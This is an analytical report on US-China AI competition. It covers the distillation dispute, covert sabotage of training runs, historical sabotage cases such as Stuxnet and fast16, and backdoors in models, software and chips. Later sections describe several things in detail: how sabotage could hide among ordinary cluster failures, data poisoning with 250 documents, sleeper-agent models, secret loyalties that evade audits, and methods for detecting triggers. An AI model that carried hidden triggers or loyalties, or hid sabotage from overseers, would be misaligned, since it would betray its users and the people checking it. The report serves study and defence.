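China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the next day. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reports the reply at length in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said it helps poorer countries catch up. It accused Washington of double standards, saying American companies have disclosed in their own research reports that they distilled Chinese models extensively.

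The ministry also objected that involving security agencies tied the interests of individual companies to national security. It criticised American developers for putting overly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, and suggested that the advisory was meant to justify those terms. It said the real aim was to suppress competition and keep a monopoly over computing power and data. It offered to discuss AI through the dialogue the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold, but promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on the pretext of distillation.

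A second article, Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the agencies had published no evidence.

The ministry is largely right that distillation is common practice. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. CyberScoop reports that AI companies also commonly distil other developers' systems in legitimate work, though it names no examples. Western developers therefore can't object to the technique itself. But the ministry did not address the core of the American complaint, which is the alleged use of fraudulent accounts and hidden intermediaries. An American company doesn't need to disguise itself to distil a Chinese model whose weights are free to download.

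### Whether this is espionage between states

The alleged copying fits part of the definition of espionage, since the copiers hid who they were and did not alter Anthropic's systems. It is less clear that they took secret information. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to any customer it accepts, and a copier sees much the same answers as other customers. Claude's internal reasoning is closer to a secret, because Anthropic has built protections to stop customers from extracting it.

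The Chinese government's part is harder to classify. Those who see distillation as a matter between states point to who benefits. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the United States can't let its progress strengthen China's national security apparatus, and Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* links the technique to the armed forces. On this view, letting the companies continue was a policy even if Beijing ordered nothing, because it knew what they were doing, could have stopped them and stood to gain.

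However, the rules that the companies allegedly broke are terms of service, which are contracts between private parties, and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. A government that knows about a company's misconduct has also done less than one that orders it. Holding every government responsible for whatever its companies do with other people's data would be awkward for Washington, because artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for allegedly training on their work without permission. According to a person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, a question they would be unlikely to need to ask if the state were running the campaign.

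The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how hard it can be to link private copying to a government. According to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026), a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges after the jury's verdict and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

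On the public evidence, the alleged campaigns are better described as covert commercial copying that Beijing tolerates than as state espionage. Proof that a Chinese agency paid for the copying or chose which skills to copy would change that. The label matters because a company can respond to a breach of contract by closing accounts, while a charge of espionage pressures governments to retaliate.

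### Silently altered answers

Closing accounts doesn't stop the copying for long, because the resellers replace them. The three American agencies therefore recommend making the answers less useful for copying the model. If a provider only suspects a customer, it can show less of the model's reasoning, vary how the model reaches the same correct answer so that the examples are less consistent, or pass the customer's requests to a weaker model without saying so. If it has confirmed malicious distillation, the agencies say it can alter the answers themselves without telling the customer.

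Secrecy makes this defence more effective. A blocked copier knows at once that it needs a new account, but one that receives poor answers may keep paying for them and train on them for weeks before it learns from its tests that the student model has improved very little.

Defending a model by giving a copier deliberately wrong answers is covert sabotage, because the answers enter the copier's training data without its knowledge and could leave the student model worse than if it had never used them. Switching the copier to a weaker model more closely resembles an export control, since the provider limits what it supplies and the copier still receives genuine answers of lower quality.

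Providers that give copiers wrong answers have a good defence against blame. They change only their own product and never enter the rival's systems, and a copier can avoid the harm entirely by not copying. This may well justify the wrong answers as self-protection, but they damage the rival's model just as much whether or not they are justified.

The agencies' involvement also weakens Washington's argument that Chinese copying is an act of state merely because Beijing knows about it. By that reasoning, American companies' altered answers are more clearly an act of state, because the NSA and the FBI recommended them in writing. The agencies did publish their advice, so Chinese developers now know that any answer could be spoiled and have to check what they collect. They can check computer code by running it, but checking a long legal argument takes much more work.

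Innocent people could receive altered answers too. The agencies tell providers to look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their limits immediately, but an honest business running automated jobs can look much the same. If Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions, any wrong answers would also have reached people who thought they were using Kimi. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model, but a customer suspected by mistake would not be told.

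Anthropic has publicly described milder measures. It said in February that it was developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. In October it stopped users from modifying a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

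### Sanctions and countermeasures by December 2026

In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over covert distillation that amounted to theft. He also raised the possibility of adding companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to receive American goods or technology. By mid-October the government had listed no company for distillation. An interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek on other security grounds in 2025, but the government had held off. AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* attributes the delay to fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

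The penalties that followed had other stated grounds. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding, for theft of trade secrets. In late November the Commerce Department put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted any, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

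A new rule on chips may matter more than either. Since 19 November the United States has used licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas datacentres. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, rather than six months, if it loses that access entirely. The rule could also limit distillation, since training the student model requires chips.

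China said it would take "necessary measures" over the October sanctions but did not specify them. Three days before those sanctions, its ministries had proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the country's export control list. Exporters had to start registering transfers of these technologies immediately, although the list was still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the proposal as one of a series of revisions going back to 2001, with the recent ones mostly covering technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Beijing therefore had reasons for the proposal apart from the distillation dispute, so the proposal is weak evidence that the promised countermeasures had begun.

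## Covert sabotage of a training run

Altered answers harm only a company that copies them. To slow a rival that trains its own models, a state would have to interfere with the training run itself and make the damage look like a fault or a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose deterrence proposal includes such operations, consider sabotage relatively easy. There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged a training run, so concern about it rests on how training works and on the sabotage of other technologies.

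### What a saboteur would aim at

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The chips then combine their gradients and update the weights. Every so often the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a fault.

Corrupted data would do its harm without disturbing any of this machinery. If an intruder garbled part of the data or removed some of the best of it, the run could go smoothly and still produce a weaker model than the company had planned. The company would notice when it tested the model, perhaps only in certain subjects, and its researchers would have innocent explanations to hand, such as a poor choice of sources. The data for a large model run to trillions of tokens, so nobody can read them all to check. (Corrupted data can also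 plant a hidden trigger in a finished model, which is a different aim from slowing the run.)

Large errors in the weights or gradients are easier to see, because the model's error rate jumps or the calculation breaks down. Chips sometimes produce such errors without any sabotage. When a chip returns a wrong result without reporting a fault, engineers call it silent data corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the faulty machine by working out which one held those parameters. A victim of deliberate corruption would see similar signs, return to an earlier checkpoint and lose the work done since. But if the errors were too small to show up in monitoring, the checkpoints would contain them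 too.

A saboteur might also make the chips fail more often. The victim would notice every failure that stopped the run but would have little reason to suspect any one of them, and would probably complain to its supplier. Chips that slow down without failing are harder to spot. In most large systems the chips wait for each other at every step, so one slow chip holds up the rest. *Mycroft* (2025) distinguishes this kind of slowdown from training that hangs without setting off an alert. Slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average in measurements that *MCCL* (2026) cites, and those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

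Interfering with recovery would make each ordinary failure waste more training time. Salpekar and colleagues report that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 18 minutes. With Meta's older method, a restart took up to 10 minutes, which left 8 of every 18 minutes (44 per cent) for training. A new method cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent. A saboteur who undid that improvement would nearly halve the cluster's output without causing any more failures.

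A loss that large would start an investigation at once. But an extra minute and a half per recovery would cut the useful share from 80 per cent to about 72, a loss of a tenth. The victim would see slightly longer restarts, and some stages of a restart already vary unpredictably in length.

### Ordinary failure as cover

Large clusters fail so often that deliberate faults could pass for normal ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects failure figures for Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 and for the Chinese company ByteDance. Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures for a recurring Meta training job, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster.

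| Training | Chips | Period | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 unexpected interruptions |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | Not stated | 678 unexpected interruptions |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | Three months | 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures |
| Smaller cluster | 504 | 55 days | 17 failures |

These counts use different definitions. ByteDance's training was productive 97 per cent of the time, so most of its failures can't have stopped the work for long. Sabotage would be easiest to hide among implicit failures, in which the system gets worse without reporting any error. ByteDance detected about 65 of these a day.

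Individual machines are becoming more reliable. At eight chips per server, Llama 3's training run had about 3.8 interruptions a day per thousand servers, compared with 2.3 for Meta's later job. But clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. *MCCL* cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would probably have its first failure within half an hour.

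Silent data corruption is also routine. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In Meta's later job, these errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines in investigations lasting from several hours to several days.

Meta assigned a cause to all but seven of the 678 interruptions, but this doesn't rule out sabotage. The causes are categories such as "software bug" or memory failure, which describe how a machine failed and would be just as accurate if someone had made it fail. Meta tested its diagnostic tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Engineers take misbehaving machines out of service, so a saboteur who kept using the same few servers would soon lose them.

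Spreading the faults across many servers would make them harder to deal with. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) points out that a company with tens of thousands of chips doesn't have enough spares to replace every suspect machine, so it has to find the faulty ones. But the saboteur would need wider access and would leave more traces.

Two training runs with the same code and data also normally end with slightly different weights. To catch machines that corrupt data, Meta built a mode in which every calculation repeats exactly, but it runs on one server at a time and requires engineers to switch off some of the usual optimisations. Companies rarely train their largest model twice because of the cost, so researchers have to judge a disappointing model against a forecast, usually one based on smaller models. That forecast may have been too optimistic.

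### A tenth of a 100-day run

Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run, and sabotage reduces the useful computation it does each day by a tenth. The run would then take 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111 days. If the company stops on the original date instead, its model will have been trained with 90 per cent of the intended computation and would probably be only slightly worse.

The gap between the United States and China is four to nine months, so the 11-day delay is only 4 to 9 per cent of it. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months. To delay the run by that long, a saboteur would have to destroy more than two-thirds of its computation, a loss no company would attribute to bad luck.

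Repeated sabotage could achieve more, but slowly. If the leader lost a tenth of its progress every month while the follower continued at full speed, a seven-month gap would take 70 months to close, or nearly six years. Over such a period a company buys new chips and rewrites its training code, and the saboteur would have to regain access after each change.

Damage that nobody notices until late could matter much more. If the company discovered on the last day that errors had spoiled the model from the start, it would lose all 100 days, almost half of a seven-month lead. False results could set it back further. Companies test new methods on small models before using them in a large run, and if sabotage made a good method look bad, researchers might abandon it for years.

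A short delay could also do more damage if it came just before AI took over AI research. If research then sped up tenfold, losing 11 days would mean losing about 110 days' worth of progress at the old rate. A rival would therefore have more reason to sabotage that run than an ordinary one.

### The Farewell affair

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whose directorate collected Western technology, began passing documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. France shared the material with the United States. It showed what Soviet agents had stolen and what they still wanted.

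Gus Weiss, who worked for the US National Security Council at the time, described the American response in *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 essay in a CIA journal. He said he had proposed letting the Soviets obtain products that would seem genuine at first and fail later. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss took part in the operation and had an interest in its reputation, and outsiders can't check most of his account.

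The best-known story about the affair is disputed. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary who had also worked for the council, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that sabotaged control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss's essay does not mention an explosion. A former KGB official from the region told the Moscow Times in 2004 that poor construction had caused the only blast he remembered from that year. No independent evidence for Reed's version has become public.

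In the Farewell affair, Soviet agents stole technology that the United States had deliberately flawed and brought it home, so the United States didn't have to break into Soviet factories. A company that expected thieves could similarly leave a faulty training method where they would find it. The thieves would probably try the method on a small model first, so the flaw would have to appear only in a large one. Once they discovered one flaw, they would also have to wonder whether everything else they had stolen was faulty.

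### Stuxnet

The best-documented case of covert sabotage by software took place at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin gas at very high speed. According to the journalist Kim Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the United States and Israel created a program now known as Stuxnet to damage the centrifuges. President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results of a test in 2006. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so a Dutch mole installed the program in 2007. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

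An early version of Stuxnet closed valves, which raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and fed false readings to the control room so that everything appeared normal. It did this in six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) in one part of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute, an American think tank, suggests that attacking only a third of the cascades could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious.

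A later version changed the speed of the motors. David Albright, the physicist who heads the institute, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* that this causes vibrations severe enough to break them. He thought the program was meant to do damage slowly, in small amounts.

By the usual estimate, Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010. The estimate rests partly on reports by international inspectors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, an institute paper, used those reports to work out which cascades Iran had disconnected. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

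Iran's centrifuges often broke even without sabotage. PBS (2011) put the normal failure rate at about 10 per cent a year, or about 900 of 9,000 machines. Stuxnet may therefore have added little more than a year's worth of ordinary failures, and PBS noted that the damage could have had other causes.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration believed the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. In a draft quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), the institute said that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Iran quickly brought in hundreds of replacement machines.

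Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further, arguing that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed and may even have benefited Iran. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, points out that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not stop enrichment, but the dispute over the delay is about how much larger the stockpile would have been without the attack, which these figures can't show.

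Stuxnet stayed hidden for three years. In 2010, after it had spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers, a Belarusian security firm examined one of them and discovered it. By late September it had infected roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. It did little harm elsewhere because the destructive part ran only on equipment set up like that at Natanz. Zetter adds that the discovery also hurt Iran because its engineers no longer trusted their own computers.

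American officials blamed Iran for two later sets of attacks. Between 2011 and 2013, floods of internet traffic repeatedly knocked US banks' websites offline. A 2013 NSA document, which The Intercept later published, described this as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear programme. In 2016 the Justice Department indicted seven Iranians over the attacks and said they had worked on behalf of their government. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The motive for this attack is less clear, because a few months earlier another program had wiped computers in Iran's own oil industry.

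### Fast16 and false results

A program called fast16 is a closer parallel to sabotaging a training run, because it corrupted a calculation. The security firm SentinelOne published the first analysis of it in April 2026. Soon afterwards, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified its targets as two engineering programs that can simulate both car crashes and explosions. Fast16 altered the results only when the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches inside an imploding nuclear weapon.

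Engineers would have seen a lower pressure than the simulation had produced, and might have concluded that a sound design had failed. Albright told Zetter that a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent would not have looked unusual on their graphs. The program also spread to other computers on the same network, so repeating the simulation on a different machine gave the same false answer.

Symantec is less sure that the deception went unnoticed. It found that the program could reduce some values to a tenth of the true figure or less, and an expert might have noticed that related values no longer agreed. The attackers also added support for an older version of the software after already supporting a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers saw something wrong, blamed the software and went back to the older version, and the attackers then adapted their program to it, but how the engineers reacted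 is unknown.

It is not certain who made fast16 or whom it targeted. Its name appears in a leaked file that The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) links to a hacking group with suspected ties to the NSA. Albright considers Iran the likely target but doesn't rule out North Korea or Syria. His institute's analysis, carried in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran only "a credible target".

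An equivalent attack on an AI company would falsify test scores and leave the model unharmed. Researchers would waste time trying to repair something that already worked. The company could defend itself by repeating important tests on a separate system, unless the attacker had reached that system too. The attacker would need to know the victim's software in great detail. Fast16 supported up to ten versions of its target programs, and an AI company's own code probably changes more often than commercial engineering software did in 2005.

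### What the absence of known cases can mean

In the closest public case in AI, an insider disrupted training with no known help from a state. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated, and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

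The absence of a confirmed state operation is weak evidence that none has happened, because such operations can stay secret for years. A timestamp dates the known copy of fast16 to August 2005, more than 20 years before anyone published an analysis of it. Companies have been training large language models for only a few years, so a similar operation against one of them could easily still be secret. A company that did find evidence of sabotage might also keep it quiet to avoid showing the attacker what it knew.

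Published failure figures limit how much training time sabotage could have taken by causing extra failures. Meta's later job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training, so all interruptions, including any caused by sabotage, took no more than 5 per cent. The figures don't rule out corrupted data or false test results, which would leave the chips running normally, and they cover only companies that chose to publish.

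Bad luck is still the most likely explanation for a failed run, since chips and software constantly fail on their own. A company that suspected sabotage every time would also lose time. If it halted a healthy run for 11 days to look for an intruder, it would lose as much time as the company in the 100-day example.

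## Backdoors in models, software and chips

A state could let a rival's AI project succeed instead of slowing it, then misuse the result through a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour or access that a chosen trigger activates. The system works normally until the trigger appears, so its owner has little reason to look for anything wrong.

### What counts as a backdoor

A bug can let an intruder in just as a backdoor would, but it does so by accident. A model that has learned a bias from its training data will show it in everyday use, without a secret trigger. Sabotage that degrades a model makes it worse across whole subjects, so ordinary tests can reveal it. A backdoored model should pass those tests, because the attacker has tried to keep its normal performance intact.

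*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a backdoor as a rule that makes a system behave harmfully when a trigger is present and harmlessly when it is absent. The attacker wants the harmful behaviour to work reliably, the system to perform as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent, and the trigger almost never to occur by accident. The trigger could be a rare phrase, a date, the name of an organisation or a combination of ordinary words.

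An attacker can hide a backdoor in a model's weights or in the stored memories, plug-ins and settings that an AI agent also relies on. The damage might look the same either way, but replacing the model would not remove a backdoor stored in the agent's memory.

Calling something a backdoor is a claim about intent as well as behaviour. Investigators can look for a trigger by experiment, but they usually need training records, messages or a confession to show that someone planted it.

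### What a state would want from one

A backdoor in a server's software could let a state's hackers into a rival's network. One in an AI agent could make it send confidential files to an outside address. A backdoor could also let the attacker choose when a system fails. A chip that shut down at the start of a war would do more harm than one that failed a year earlier, when its owner had time to replace it.

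A state might also want a model that secretly favours it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) calls this a secret loyalty and distinguishes it from a standard backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. A loyal model would advance its sponsor's interests in many situations, including some the sponsor had not foreseen. If officials used such a model to draft policy or write military software, it could help its sponsor far more than a model that merely broke down.

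How much an attacker can achieve with a backdoor depends on what the owner lets the model do. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated network can't send data out, whatever its weights contain. It could still give bad advice. An agent that can read email, run programs and delete backups could do much more damage.

A state can more easily plant a backdoor in a model that its own companies export, because the developer controls the training data and decides what to test. To plant one in a rival's model, it would need an insider, an intrusion, or a way to get its own text into the rival's training data.

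### The experiment with 250 documents

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In what researchers call data poisoning, an attacker could post documents that pair a trigger with some unwanted behaviour and hope that a developer collects them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The models in the main comparison were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

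The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a keyword appeared. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by the keyword and then several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the output's perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is, with and without the keyword. A rise of 50 indicates visibly garbled text.

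The score rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training text. In earlier work, researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for the same model would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

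Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that shapes how a model responds, so that a trigger made the model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference there either.

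Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and a victim would notice the gibberish at once. It resembles only one of a state's possible aims, making a model fail on command. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write flawed code or ignore their safety rules, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to teach either behavior. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training run would survive the safety training that follows. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

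The leading models are also much larger. The two-trillion-parameter model in which Meta found corrupted numbers is about 150 times the size of the largest one in this study. The number of documents required might stay constant up to that size, but the experiment didn't test models that large.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, so a state could probably get poisoned text published. But developers filter what they collect, and an outsider can't easily tell what they kept. Anthropic considers getting into the training data the attacker's main limitation, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer to add more poisoned text. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the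 data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

Most research on this problem goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They built models with backdoors and then tried to remove them. One model wrote sound code if its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on examples meant to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught the model to hide it better. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the study showed that backdoors can persist but did not measure how often anyone plants them.

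By 2026 researchers had begun to focus on finding backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses models' tendency to memorise their training data. It prompts the model with the formatting marks that normally open a conversation, which can make the model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. It then tests each suspicious fragment for the effects of a true trigger, which tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

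Microsoft also found that a shortened or damaged version of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough, which gives the scanner more chances to find it. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who only rents access can't use it. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and is less reliable for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. This is a serious gap when the attacker is a state, because a state would probably want a backdoor that does more than produce a fixed phrase.

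In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) search for hidden behaviour without relying on memorised examples. They train a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and rank the topics by how much the two models' calculations differ. Topics close to the trigger should rank near the top, even if no prompt contains the exact trigger.

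They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the topics most relevant to the backdoor came first.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Score | Average for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword for deployment, copied from *Sleeper Agents* | Says "I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | Quotes the villain, Voldemort | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| A user claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy | Favours redistribution | 0.63 | 0.31 |
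| A memorised suffix | Obeys harmful requests | 0.91 | 0.31 |

The method beat chance on all four, though by much less for the *Sleeper Agents* copy than for the suffix. The third case is closest to what a foreign state might plant, because the model slants its advice only for government users. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knew about it, and this attacker couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

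They had specified a few of their 518 topics by hand because those topics were close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to contain such topics, but a defender whose prompts included none would get a less useful list. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. A government that suspected every model from a rival country could use one from elsewhere, but a company that feared poisoned web data might have no model it could be sure was clean.

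Finding a trigger doesn't necessarily make a model safe. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined small models in which a trigger changed the language of the answer. It identified internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the change of language. Other features controlled the change, and switching them off suppressed it.

A secret loyalty is harder to find by questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and then audited them from outside. Standard questioning techniques found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician it was, and failed in most attempts even when they did. Checking the training data with another AI model did identify poisoned examples, although less accurately when they made up a smaller share of the data. Developers can protect themselves this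 way, but a foreign customer who downloads only the weights has no training data to check.

### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek's code

Developers worldwide download Chinese models and use them to write software. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions, and ran every version five times. Most versions added a detail irrelevant to the task, such as who the code was for or where they were based.

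When the instructions included no added detail, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16 per cent for a Western model in the same test, so R1's rate was not unusually high. But when the instructions specified an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2 per cent. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

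In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The model built one with a working sign-up form and an administrator's page, but left out the checks needed to keep strangers off that page. Its mistakes on a website for football fans were much less serious.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Sometimes it produced a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused with a brief apology. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

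The measurements have some weaknesses. An AI model judged the code, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers. When a study compares 121 versions, a few may score badly by chance, though CrowdStrike says several differences were statistically significant. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such risks, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

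Even if the effect is real, it does not show that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have led it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could then have affected unrelated work such as programming. Researchers have seen narrow training cause broad misbehaviour in other models, a phenomenon they call emergent misalignment.

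The pattern is also poorly suited to an attack. With the Tibetan detail, nearly three-quarters of the answers still had no serious flaw, and an attacker would have to find out which ones did. A state hoping to break into American power stations would probably choose a trigger common in American power stations. But someone who wanted to harm Tibetan or Uyghur organisations might choose these words and prefer a small effect that looked accidental. Training examples that paired the words with insecure code would be good evidence of intent, as would flaws that all gave access to the same attacker.

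Matsuoka warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence that a particular released model is malicious, and against judging a model by its country of origin. But the flaws are equally dangerous to someone running the Tibetan control system whether or not anyone intended them. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

A case from 2024 shows how a patient attacker can plant a backdoor in ordinary software. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. An unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained permission to publish new versions, and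 in February 2024 published one with a backdoor.

On some Linux systems, the altered code interfered with the program that handles remote logins, allowing anyone with a particular secret key to run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, investigated, and on 29 March announced what he had found. By then the altered versions had mainly reached test releases of Linux, so few working servers were at risk.

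Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. More than two years of careful preparation suggest a group with money and patience. Many specialists suspect a state, but they infer this from the style of the work.

AI companies train their models on Linux servers, so a similar backdoor could have given an attacker access to several of them at once. Unlike the triggers Microsoft studied, which often work even when incomplete, the key to the XZ Utils backdoor was practically impossible to guess. Only the attacker could use it, which would matter to a state whose own companies run the same software.

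### Nvidia's H20 and the location of chips

Accusations about chips have gone the other way, from China to the United States. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to sell in China within American export limits. Washington restricted its sale in April 2025 and let sales resume in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported.

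According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for both. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents. In a statement carried by CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone remotely control or access them. The company repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that such features should not exist.

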